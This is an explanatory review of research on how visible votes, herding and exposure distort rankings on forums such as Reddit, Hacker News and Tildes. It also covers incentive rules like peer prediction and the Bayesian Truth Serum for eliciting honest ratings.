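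The researchers randomly assigned each participant to an independent group or to one of eight "worlds". Participants in the independent group couldn't see other people's choices. Those in a world could see how often earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. All songs began with zero downloads. Since the worlds had the same songs and similar people, any large difference between them had to come from chance and from people's responses to earlier choices.

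Popular songs took a larger share of downloads in each of the eight worlds than in the independent group. The songs' shares also varied more from one world to another than between random halves of the independent group. Both effects were stronger in a second experiment, which listed the songs in order of downloads instead of scattering them randomly over a grid. Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its downloads in the independent group. They found that the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the songs in between.

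*Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators* (Stoddard, 2015) describes a later analysis of the same data, in which Krumme and colleagues found that other people's choices affected which songs participants listened to, but not how likely they were to download a song after hearing it. This suggests that the distortion came almost entirely from the exposure effect rather than from people following the crowd's taste. The ranking was still partly a matter of luck, even though people downloaded what they liked.

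In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts ran an experiment with 12,207 participants and inverted the popularity ranking, so that the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. But the ranking as a whole didn't stay inverted, partly because the best songs eventually recovered.

*Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* describes how such a recovery can happen. Many people choose whatever is popular, but a substantial number ignore popularity and choose the better option. Their choices raise its count, which leads a few more people to choose it, until it takes the lead. This requires enough independent people to come across the better option. A determined listener could look through a list of 48 songs, but few readers look through 600 comments.

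### Correcting the votes for exposure

Stoddard wanted to know whether real sites distort rankings as much as the music market did. He defined an article's quality as the score it would get if every article were shown to the same number of randomly chosen users, with scores and comment counts hidden. To estimate this, he recorded votes every ten minutes for about two weeks in 2014 on five Reddit communities and on Hacker News, a similar site for technology news.

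The method relies on articles moving up and down the page. Suppose articles in position 40 generally get a quarter of the votes they get in position 10. Then an article that collects 3 votes in ten minutes at position 40 is about as good as one that collects 12 in the same time at position 10. Stoddard's full model also accounts for an article's age and the effect of its current score on voters.

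He tested the model by applying it to the eight worlds of the music market to predict downloads in the group that saw the songs in random order without counts. The predictions were too low by about the same proportion for every song, so they put the songs in nearly the right order.

The rank correlation between articles' estimated quality and their final scores was 0.80 for Hacker News and between 0.54 and 0.75 for the five Reddit communities. A correlation of 1 would mean the two rankings were identical. Articles of similar quality often ended up with very different scores, but mediocre articles seldom became the most popular, and good ones seldom ended up near the bottom. Stoddard considered this relationship closer than the one in the music market, where the same method gave 0.57, although two of the Reddit communities also had correlations of about 0.57.

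These figures may be too favourable, because Stoddard estimated quality from the same votes that produced the scores. If people vote up anything from a famous website without reading it, the model counts the website's fame as quality. For two communities, he left out the effect of the current score because the full model gave implausible results, so any tendency to follow the displayed score would also count as quality there. Stoddard also co-wrote GuessTheKarma, which says that without independent judgements it is unclear how well such a model has to fit before we can learn anything from it about users' preferences.

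A more serious limitation is that the model needs several observations of each article. About 5,000 articles appeared on Hacker News during the study, but only 1,500 reached the main ranking. The rest disappeared too quickly for Stoddard to estimate their quality. His conclusion therefore applies only to articles that received a reasonable amount of attention, and he thought some good articles probably never did.

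He also found an example of how much early exposure matters. Among articles that entered the main ranking with exactly three votes within half an hour of submission, the starting page depended largely on what else was in the ranking at that moment. Articles that started on the first page finished with a median score of 35, compared with 5 for the second page and 4 for the third.

### Can visible votes improve the ranking?

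So far, independent judgement has been the standard for checking whether visible votes cause errors. Celis, Krafft and Kobe (2016) saw no reason to assume that people judge better alone than after seeing what others think, so in *Sequential Voting Promotes Collective Discovery in Social Recommendation Systems* they measured quality by how much people learned.

The researchers set up two short online courses, one on styles of art and one on programming, with 1,211 paid workers as the students. For each question, ten people wrote explanations of their answers. Groups of 25 others then voted for the explanations they thought were good. Some groups saw the votes so far, with the explanations sorted by votes, and others saw the explanations in random order without votes. New students then read only the two explanations with the most votes and took a test.

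Students who read explanations chosen through visible votes reported learning more than those who read explanations chosen through hidden votes (p = 0.0005). They also reported learning more than students who read random explanations or the ones the researchers had rated highest. They had the highest average test scores too, but the difference between visible and hidden votes wasn't statistically significant.

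Explanations chosen with visible votes did best in students' reports and may have done best on the tests, but three outside professors gave significantly higher grades to the explanations the researchers chose. The professors' grades did not differ significantly between the two kinds of voting, though they slightly favored the explanations chosen with hidden votes.

The evidence is weaker than it appears from the number of students. In each course, only one group of 25 voted without seeing other votes, and about 100 students read the explanations it chose. If that group happened to choose a dull explanation, all of those students would have read it. Celis and colleagues allowed for differences between groups in one analysis, but only two groups voted this way, which is too few to show how much such groups normally vary.

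Still, visible votes might help a small group find good explanations. With ten explanations and only 25 voters, voters who each start at a random place may spread their votes thinly. Sorting by votes directs later voters to the promising explanations, which they can then compare. Celis and colleagues suspected that herding helped in this way, but also thought that some voters might have been correcting the ranking, as Amazon's voters seem to do. Because the groups with visible votes also saw a sorted list, the experiment can't separate the effects of the scores and the order.

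### When the better answer catches up

Much of the disagreement between these studies disappears once we consider how much better one item is than another. Burghardt, Hogg and colleagues (2020) showed this in *Origins of Algorithmic Instabilities in Crowdsourced Ranking*, using questions with known answers, such as how many dots a picture contained or how much longer one line was than another. They gave paid workers two possible answers and asked which was better. Workers chose the top answer 52% of the time with no label, and 59% of the time when it was labelled the most popular, a label the researchers had assigned at random.

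Burghardt and colleagues explained the choices with a simple model. Some workers choose at random. Of the others, a share p picks the top answer regardless of its content, and the rest pick the answer closer to their own guess. The label raised p from 0.05 to 0.21.

Suppose p is 0.2 and the worse answer is on top. Of 100 workers who don't choose at random, 20 pick the top answer automatically and 80 judge for themselves. If 75% of those 80 prefer the better answer, it gets 60 votes and will eventually take the lead. If only 55% prefer it, it gets 44 votes and stays behind.

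| Share who prefer the better answer on their own judgement | Its share of votes when second | Its share of votes when first |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 44% | 64% |
| 62.5% | 50% | 70% |
| 75% | 60% | 80% |
| 90% | 72% | 92% |

The better answer is sure to end up first only if more than 62.5% of people would choose it independently. The general threshold is 1/(2(1 − p)), and workers who choose at random don't change it because they split evenly. Below the threshold, whichever answer gains an early lead can keep it, however many votes follow. In the researchers' simulations, the worse of two similar answers was often still first after 20,000 votes, even when both started with none.

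Burghardt and colleagues point out that the music market fits this pattern, because the best and worst songs usually ended up in the right part of the ranking while the positions of those in the middle were unpredictable. The courses fit it too, since only a few of the programming explanations were good, and visible and hidden votes selected much the same ones. In GuessTheKarma, the average majority was about 61%, just below the threshold, so it isn't surprising that Reddit got many of those pairs wrong. However, the exact threshold comes from people comparing two answers to questions about dots and lines, and p could be quite different on a forum.

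People who trust the label or just want to save effort would produce the same ranking as people who want to match the crowd, so the model doesn't depend on that motive.

### Close calls and buried comments

A measure that counts how many pairs of comments are in the right order gives every mistake the same weight, but some mistakes affect many more readers than others. If 62% of readers would like one comment and 60% another, putting the second one first disappoints 20 more readers in every 1,000. If the top comment appeals to 60% and nobody sees one that would have appealed to 90%, it disappoints 300 more in every 1,000.

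Most of the pairs that votes ranked wrongly in GuessTheKarma were probably posts of nearly equal quality. Buried posts are harder to study because they have almost no votes to analyse. Burghardt's workers always saw both answers, so the better one could catch up in votes. A comment that hardly anyone sees cannot catch up this way, even if every vote is sincere.

In GuessTheKarma's most unequal pairs, top images beat low-scoring ones almost 90% of the time, so someone who reads only the top of the page will usually see good material. But the low-scoring image won about one time in ten. In a community with 1,000 images, the bottom half contains 500. If a tenth of those really were better than a typical top image, there would be 50 of them, as many as there are images in the top 5%. The true number could be much smaller, because the study had few pairs of this kind and sampling errors may explain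 some of the low-scoring images' wins. Even so, a high score seems to be a more reliable sign of a good post than a low score is of a bad one.

Links and videos that fail can be posted again. Stoddard looked at videos that became popular on Reddit's main video community in 2012 and had more than a million YouTube views. Only 59% of them had succeeded the first time someone posted them. People rarely post the same comment twice, and by the time anyone did, most readers would have left the thread. Comment rankings may therefore bury good material more permanently than these studies of posts suggest.

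Buried comments also can't influence what people write next. *Popularity Feedback Constrains Innovation in Cultural Markets* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants could build on one another's images. When they saw how popular each image was, they preferred to build on the popular ones and made less radical changes, so the images became less varied and improved more slowly. If commenters respond to top-ranked comments in the same way, ranking could prevent better comments from being written. Comparing the existing comments with independent judgements wouldn't detect this.

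## Hiding scores and rewarding honest votes

A site can test why people vote as they do by changing what voters see or what they earn. Hiding scores should weaken information cascades and crowd-following, and shuffling the comments should remove most of the exposure effect. Neither change removes a reward for matching the final result, such as the points Community Notes contributors earn.

### Hacker News and Tildes

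In the spring of 2011, Hacker News stopped showing the scores of comments. Its founder, Paul Graham, writing as pg (2011), explained in *Poll* that he wanted to stop people from trying to score points off one another. He thought the change had worked to some extent but had made other things worse, and he asked users whether they preferred scores shown or hidden. Showing them won by 2,376 points to 1,772, but Graham thought the vote was close enough that he should wait before deciding. Scores were still hidden in May, when *Want Hacker News Comment Scores Back?* (HNPoints, 2011) offered a way to restore them.

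Graham wanted to change the tone of arguments, not to find out whether voters followed one another. He doesn't seem to have published figures on how voting changed. A user called Jebdm (2011) suggested showing scores on half the threads, which would have been a much better test. The site also hid scores only partly, since it still greyed out low-scoring comments.

A few users did report changes after scores were hidden. One had usually left a comment alone at 0 or −1, because its author had probably got the message, but now voted down comments that didn't need another down vote. Another noticed that leading users' average scores had risen and suspected that hiding scores was the cause. Both observations fit target voting, because people who can't see a comment's score can't tell when it has reached the level they think it deserves. But these are only anecdotes, and one user reported casting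 fewer up votes and down votes.

Tildes, a small discussion site without downvotes, hid its vote counts for a week in June 2019. In *Comment vote counts are now visible again* (2019), some users said they had voted less that week, but the daily averages that Deimos, who runs the site, posted don't show an overall drop. Comments averaged 3.86 votes from 7 to 13 June, compared with 3.54 from 30 May to 5 June. The daily figure had varied between 3.00 and 4.47 before the experiment, so the 9% rise could easily be chance.

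If many Tildes users had been voting because they enjoyed joining a visible majority, the average should probably have fallen. But the average doesn't show which comments got the votes. If voters follow scores, hiding scores should spread votes more evenly, and Deimos didn't report whether that happened.

### Reddit's delayed scores

Since 2013, the moderators of a Reddit forum have been able to hide each comment's score for between a minute and a day after the comment appears. Readers can still vote and sort by score, so they can work out roughly how comments compare. Tausczik and Cupani (2020), in *How Collaborative Filtering Shapes Discussion on Reddit*, found 34 forums about programming and data science that used the setting, typically for about an hour. They matched these with 34 similar forums that showed scores from the start. The last three rows of the table cover only posts that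 received a reply.

| Measure | Scores visible | Scores hidden at first |
|---|---|---|
| Posts with at least one reply | 71% | 80% |
| Replies with links, per post | 0.92 | 1.07 |
| Blocks of code, per post | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| Poor replies, per post | 0.10 | 0.16 |

Tausczik and Cupani argue that visible scores discourage people from joining in but reward those who make an effort, for example by writing code. They had also expected hidden scores to weaken the advantage of early comments and so lead to more extensive discussion. They found little or no evidence of this in the language people used or in who replied to whom. Their test of herding is only indirect, because Reddit doesn't reveal when people vote.

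The increase in poor replies may partly reflect how people voted. Tausczik and Cupani counted a reply as poor if moderators deleted it or if its score was 0 or below. Reddit comments start at 1, so a single down vote is enough to make a reply count as poor. On the site that Muchnik studied, some readers voted up comments that had received an undeserved down vote, but readers can't do this if they can't see the score. Hiding scores could therefore leave more comments at 0 even if the comments were no worse.

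Moderators also chose whether to hide scores. Before matching, the forums that hid scores had about twice as many moderators as the rest, and more moderators may delete more comments. Matching reduced such differences, but it can't account for any the researchers didn't measure.

### Hiding ratings until after the vote

*How Public Opinion Forms* (Wu and Huberman, 2008) compared a site that showed people earlier ratings before they voted with one that hid them until afterwards. According to Glenski and Weninger's summary, opinions followed regular patterns on the site that hid ratings, but on the other site they either stayed neutral or formed a polarised consensus, with new ratings reinforcing earlier ones.

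Either an information cascade or a wish to match the crowd could produce this result. So could some other difference between the sites, because nobody assigned users to them at random.

In *Public Discourse in the Web Does Not Exhibit Group Polarization*, Wu and Huberman (2008) found nearly the opposite on Amazon, where reviewers could also see earlier ratings. Across 16,454 books, the average rating fell by 0.4 stars between the first review and the twentieth. Later reviewers also tended to give ratings further from the average they saw. Wu and Huberman suggest that people bother to write a review when they can change the average. After 100 five-star reviews, another five-star review leaves the average unchanged, but a one-star review lowers it by 0.04 stars.

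Later reviewers may also be different people, since an author's fans often buy a book first. But ratings on the film site IMDb give some support to the effort explanation. Users could rate a film with or without writing a comment, and those who wrote one rated the top films lower and the worst films higher than users in general did.

The contrarian reviewers on Amazon are weak evidence that comment voters resist the crowd, because voting on a comment takes much less effort than writing a review. Jyte, a site where people agreed or disagreed with a claim in one click, is a closer comparison, and Wu and Huberman mention in a footnote that they saw strong polarisation there.

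### What readers lose without scores

Many readers use scores to choose what to read. One Hacker News user didn't want to read all 204 comments on Graham's poll, however good they were, but did want to read the best dozen. Sorting by score helps only partly, because an excellent reply to a dull comment stays beneath it. If scores are hidden, nothing marks that reply for a reader skimming the page.

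Tildes users missed scores for other reasons. One treated a sudden drop in votes partway down the page as a landmark. Another felt the site had become lonelier, because votes had shown writers that people were reading their comments. But some enjoyed forming their own opinion of a comment without first seeing its score, and felt less urge to reply angrily to popular comments they disagreed with.

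Bohren, Hakimov and Santos-Pinto (2026), in *Beyond the Stars*, measured the value of ratings to consumers in an online experiment. When consumers had similar tastes, ratings helped them choose better products and earn more. When tastes differed, ratings didn't change average earnings, but shifted money towards the type of consumer that early ratings happened to favour. If comments work the same way, hiding scores would hurt readers more on a forum about tax rules, where most readers want the same thing from a comment, than on one about jokes, where tastes differ.

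A site could show a comment's score only to people who have already voted on it. The score then can't influence their first vote, but readers can't use it to choose what to read, and one Hacker News user worried that people would vote just to see the number. A Tildes user, kfwyre, proposed displaying no score above 10. That would hide the difference between 11 votes and 62, but would still show the first few votes, which are enough to start a cascade. kfwyre also proposed ordering comments by the capped score and breaking ties randomly, which is more useful because a good late comment with 11 votes could sometimes appear above an early one with 62.

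### Random order

Reddit's contest mode lists comments in random order and hides their scores, so that entries in a photo competition, for example, have a similar chance of being seen. Reddit doesn't appear to have published a comparison of votes with and without contest mode. Such a comparison would show the combined effect of the two changes, but not how much each contributes.

Glenski and Weninger describe an experiment by Lerman and Hogg that varied the order of posts. Random order produced the least biased ratings, but it showed people many uninteresting posts. Ordering by popularity produced inconsistent results, because small early differences in votes affected the final ratings.

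Random order also spreads votes thinly. Suppose 2,000 people each read 20 of a page's 600 comments, chosen at random. Each comment gets about 67 readers. If 15% of readers would vote for one comment and 10% for another, the two will get about 10 and 7 votes on average. By chance alone, the better comment will tie or lose nearly a quarter of the time. Readers also miss most of the best comments, since someone who reads 20 at random will find on average only one of the best 30.

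### Paying people to agree

Some platforms want to reward careful raters but have no correct answers to check them against. A simple solution, called output agreement, is to pay two people whenever they give the same answer. But the answer they are most likely to share may not be the one they believe. If two strangers have to describe a photograph of a Norwich terrier in one word, someone who recognises the breed is more likely to be paid for writing "dog".

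The same thing can happen with votes. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that nine comments in ten appeal to 80% of readers and the rest to 20%. A reader who dislikes a comment should still think there is a 61.5% chance that another reader likes it. If the reader gets one point for matching that other reader, an up vote earns 0.62 points on average and a down vote 0.38, so the reader votes up. Everyone else should vote up too, and once they all do, they can earn the full reward without reading the comments.

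*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2005) proposed a better rule, called peer prediction. It uses one person's report to forecast another's, and pays the first person according to how accurate the forecast is. In the example, the platform turns an up vote into a forecast that the next reader has a 78.4% chance of voting up, and a down vote into a forecast of 61.5%. It then pays the voter the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the next reader's actual vote, plus a constant if the platform wants to keep payments positive.

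The reader who dislikes the comment believes that 61.5% is right. Ignoring the constant, the two votes are worth

- down: 0.615 ln(0.615) + 0.385 ln(0.385) = −0.67
- up: 0.615 ln(0.784) + 0.385 ln(0.216) = −0.74

so the honest vote pays slightly more, even though the reader expects to be in the minority. Under this rule, people expect to earn most when the platform's forecast equals their own belief, and an honest vote produces exactly that forecast.

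Peer prediction works only if the platform knows how opinions usually vary, which in the example means knowing all the percentages. Honest voting is also not the only equilibrium. Voters could instead agree to vote everything up without reading, and each would then get ln(0.784), or −0.24, which is more than the −0.56 that honest voters average.

### Rewarding surprisingly common answers

Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data*, removed the need for the platform to know these percentages. Each person gives an answer and also predicts what share of people will give each answer. An answer then earns

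ln(actual share / average predicted share),

where the average is a geometric mean. Suppose 40% of people vote a comment up when the average prediction was 25%. "Up" earns ln(0.40/0.25) = ln(1.6) = 0.47. "Down" has a share of 60% against a prediction of 75%, so it earns ln(0.8) = −0.22. Most people voted down, but "up" pays more because it was more common than people had predicted.

A second payment rewards accurate predictions, so that people don't make them up. If the two payments have equal weight, someone who predicted 25% would earn 0.05 less than someone who predicted 40%.

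This encourages honesty because people's own opinions are evidence about what others think. A reader who dislikes a comment should expect more people to dislike it than those who like it will predict. That reader should therefore expect others to underestimate how many people will vote "down", even if "down" is unlikely to win.

The table gives the expected reward under each rule for the reader in the earlier example, if everyone else is honest. The last row is for a large crowd and leaves out the reward for predictions.

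| Rule | Vote up, against own opinion | Vote down, honestly |
|---|---|---|
| One point for matching another reader | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Peer prediction | −0.74 | −0.67 |
| Bayesian Truth Serum | −0.31 | 0.13 |

Prelec's method rewards only the voters, so a site using it could still rank comments by their share of up votes, and those votes should now be honest.

Prelec's result requires a large crowd whose members start with the same beliefs about how opinions vary and update those beliefs using their own opinion. They also have to answer without seeing other people's answers, try to earn as much as possible and expect everyone else to be honest.

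Casual voting rarely meets these conditions. Forum voters usually see the score and click once, without predicting how others will vote. Many comments get so few votes that one voter can noticeably change the result. People with several accounts could also make their preferred answer look surprisingly common by predicting that few others would choose it. Players of GuessTheKarma gave both their own preference and a guess about Reddit's, but they had chosen to play a guessing game. Most forum voters probably wouldn't want to answer a second question each time they vote.

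On an ordinary forum, such payments could also do more harm than good. Voters there gain little by matching the crowd, so a reward for honesty would be mostly unnecessary, and it would give some of them a new reason to manipulate votes. The methods make more sense on platforms that already reward or exclude raters based on their record.

### Weighting raters by stability

Raters in the smaller camp on Community Notes seem to have become more cautious after the platform began to reward agreement with the verdict on a note. Alimohammadi and colleagues propose judging raters by how stable their ratings are instead of by how often they match the verdict.

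Their method starts with the ratings that the platform's existing model predicts. It measures how much each person's ratings usually differ from those predictions, then refits the model with more weight on people whose errors are small. Each person's weight is one divided by their average squared error, so a rater who is typically off by 0.2 gets a weight of 25, and one who is typically off by 0.5 gets 4.

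Someone in the smaller camp can therefore disagree with the majority on every controversial note and keep full influence, as long as the disagreements fit that person's position. Under the current rule, they could lose points for each disagreement.

Alimohammadi and colleagues tested the method on ratings from July 2023 to June 2024, predicting each week's ratings from earlier ones. The median error fell by 27.99% but the mean error by only 5.73%, which suggests that many large errors remained. The researchers argue that better predictions would let the platform reach verdicts sooner. This could matter because, in research they cite, notes cut reposts by about 50% when they appeared within 12 hours and by less than 10% after about 48 hours. But they didn't measure whether verdicts would come sooner.

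Better prediction also doesn't show that the verdicts would be more accurate. If raters are all guessing the same outcome, a model could predict their ratings well even if those ratings don't reflect what they think of the notes. The proof that the new weights give the most precise estimates assumes that everyone already rates honestly.

The method may also penalise people for objections that only an expert would raise, because the model's single scale of positions can explain disagreement between two camps but not these objections. Suppose a tax accountant's ratings typically differ from the model's predictions by 0.2. The accountant then spots a mistake in a note that both camps like, and rates it 0 when the model predicted 0.9. If this is one of 20 ratings, the accountant's average squared error rises from 0.04 to about 0.08, and their weight falls from 25 to about 13.

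Alimohammadi and colleagues didn't test how raters would respond to the new rule, and they call its effect on incentives a separate question. Raters who knew about the rule would have less reason to guess the verdict, but they might instead guess what rating the model predicts for someone in their position. The accountant, for example, could protect their influence by rating the note helpful.
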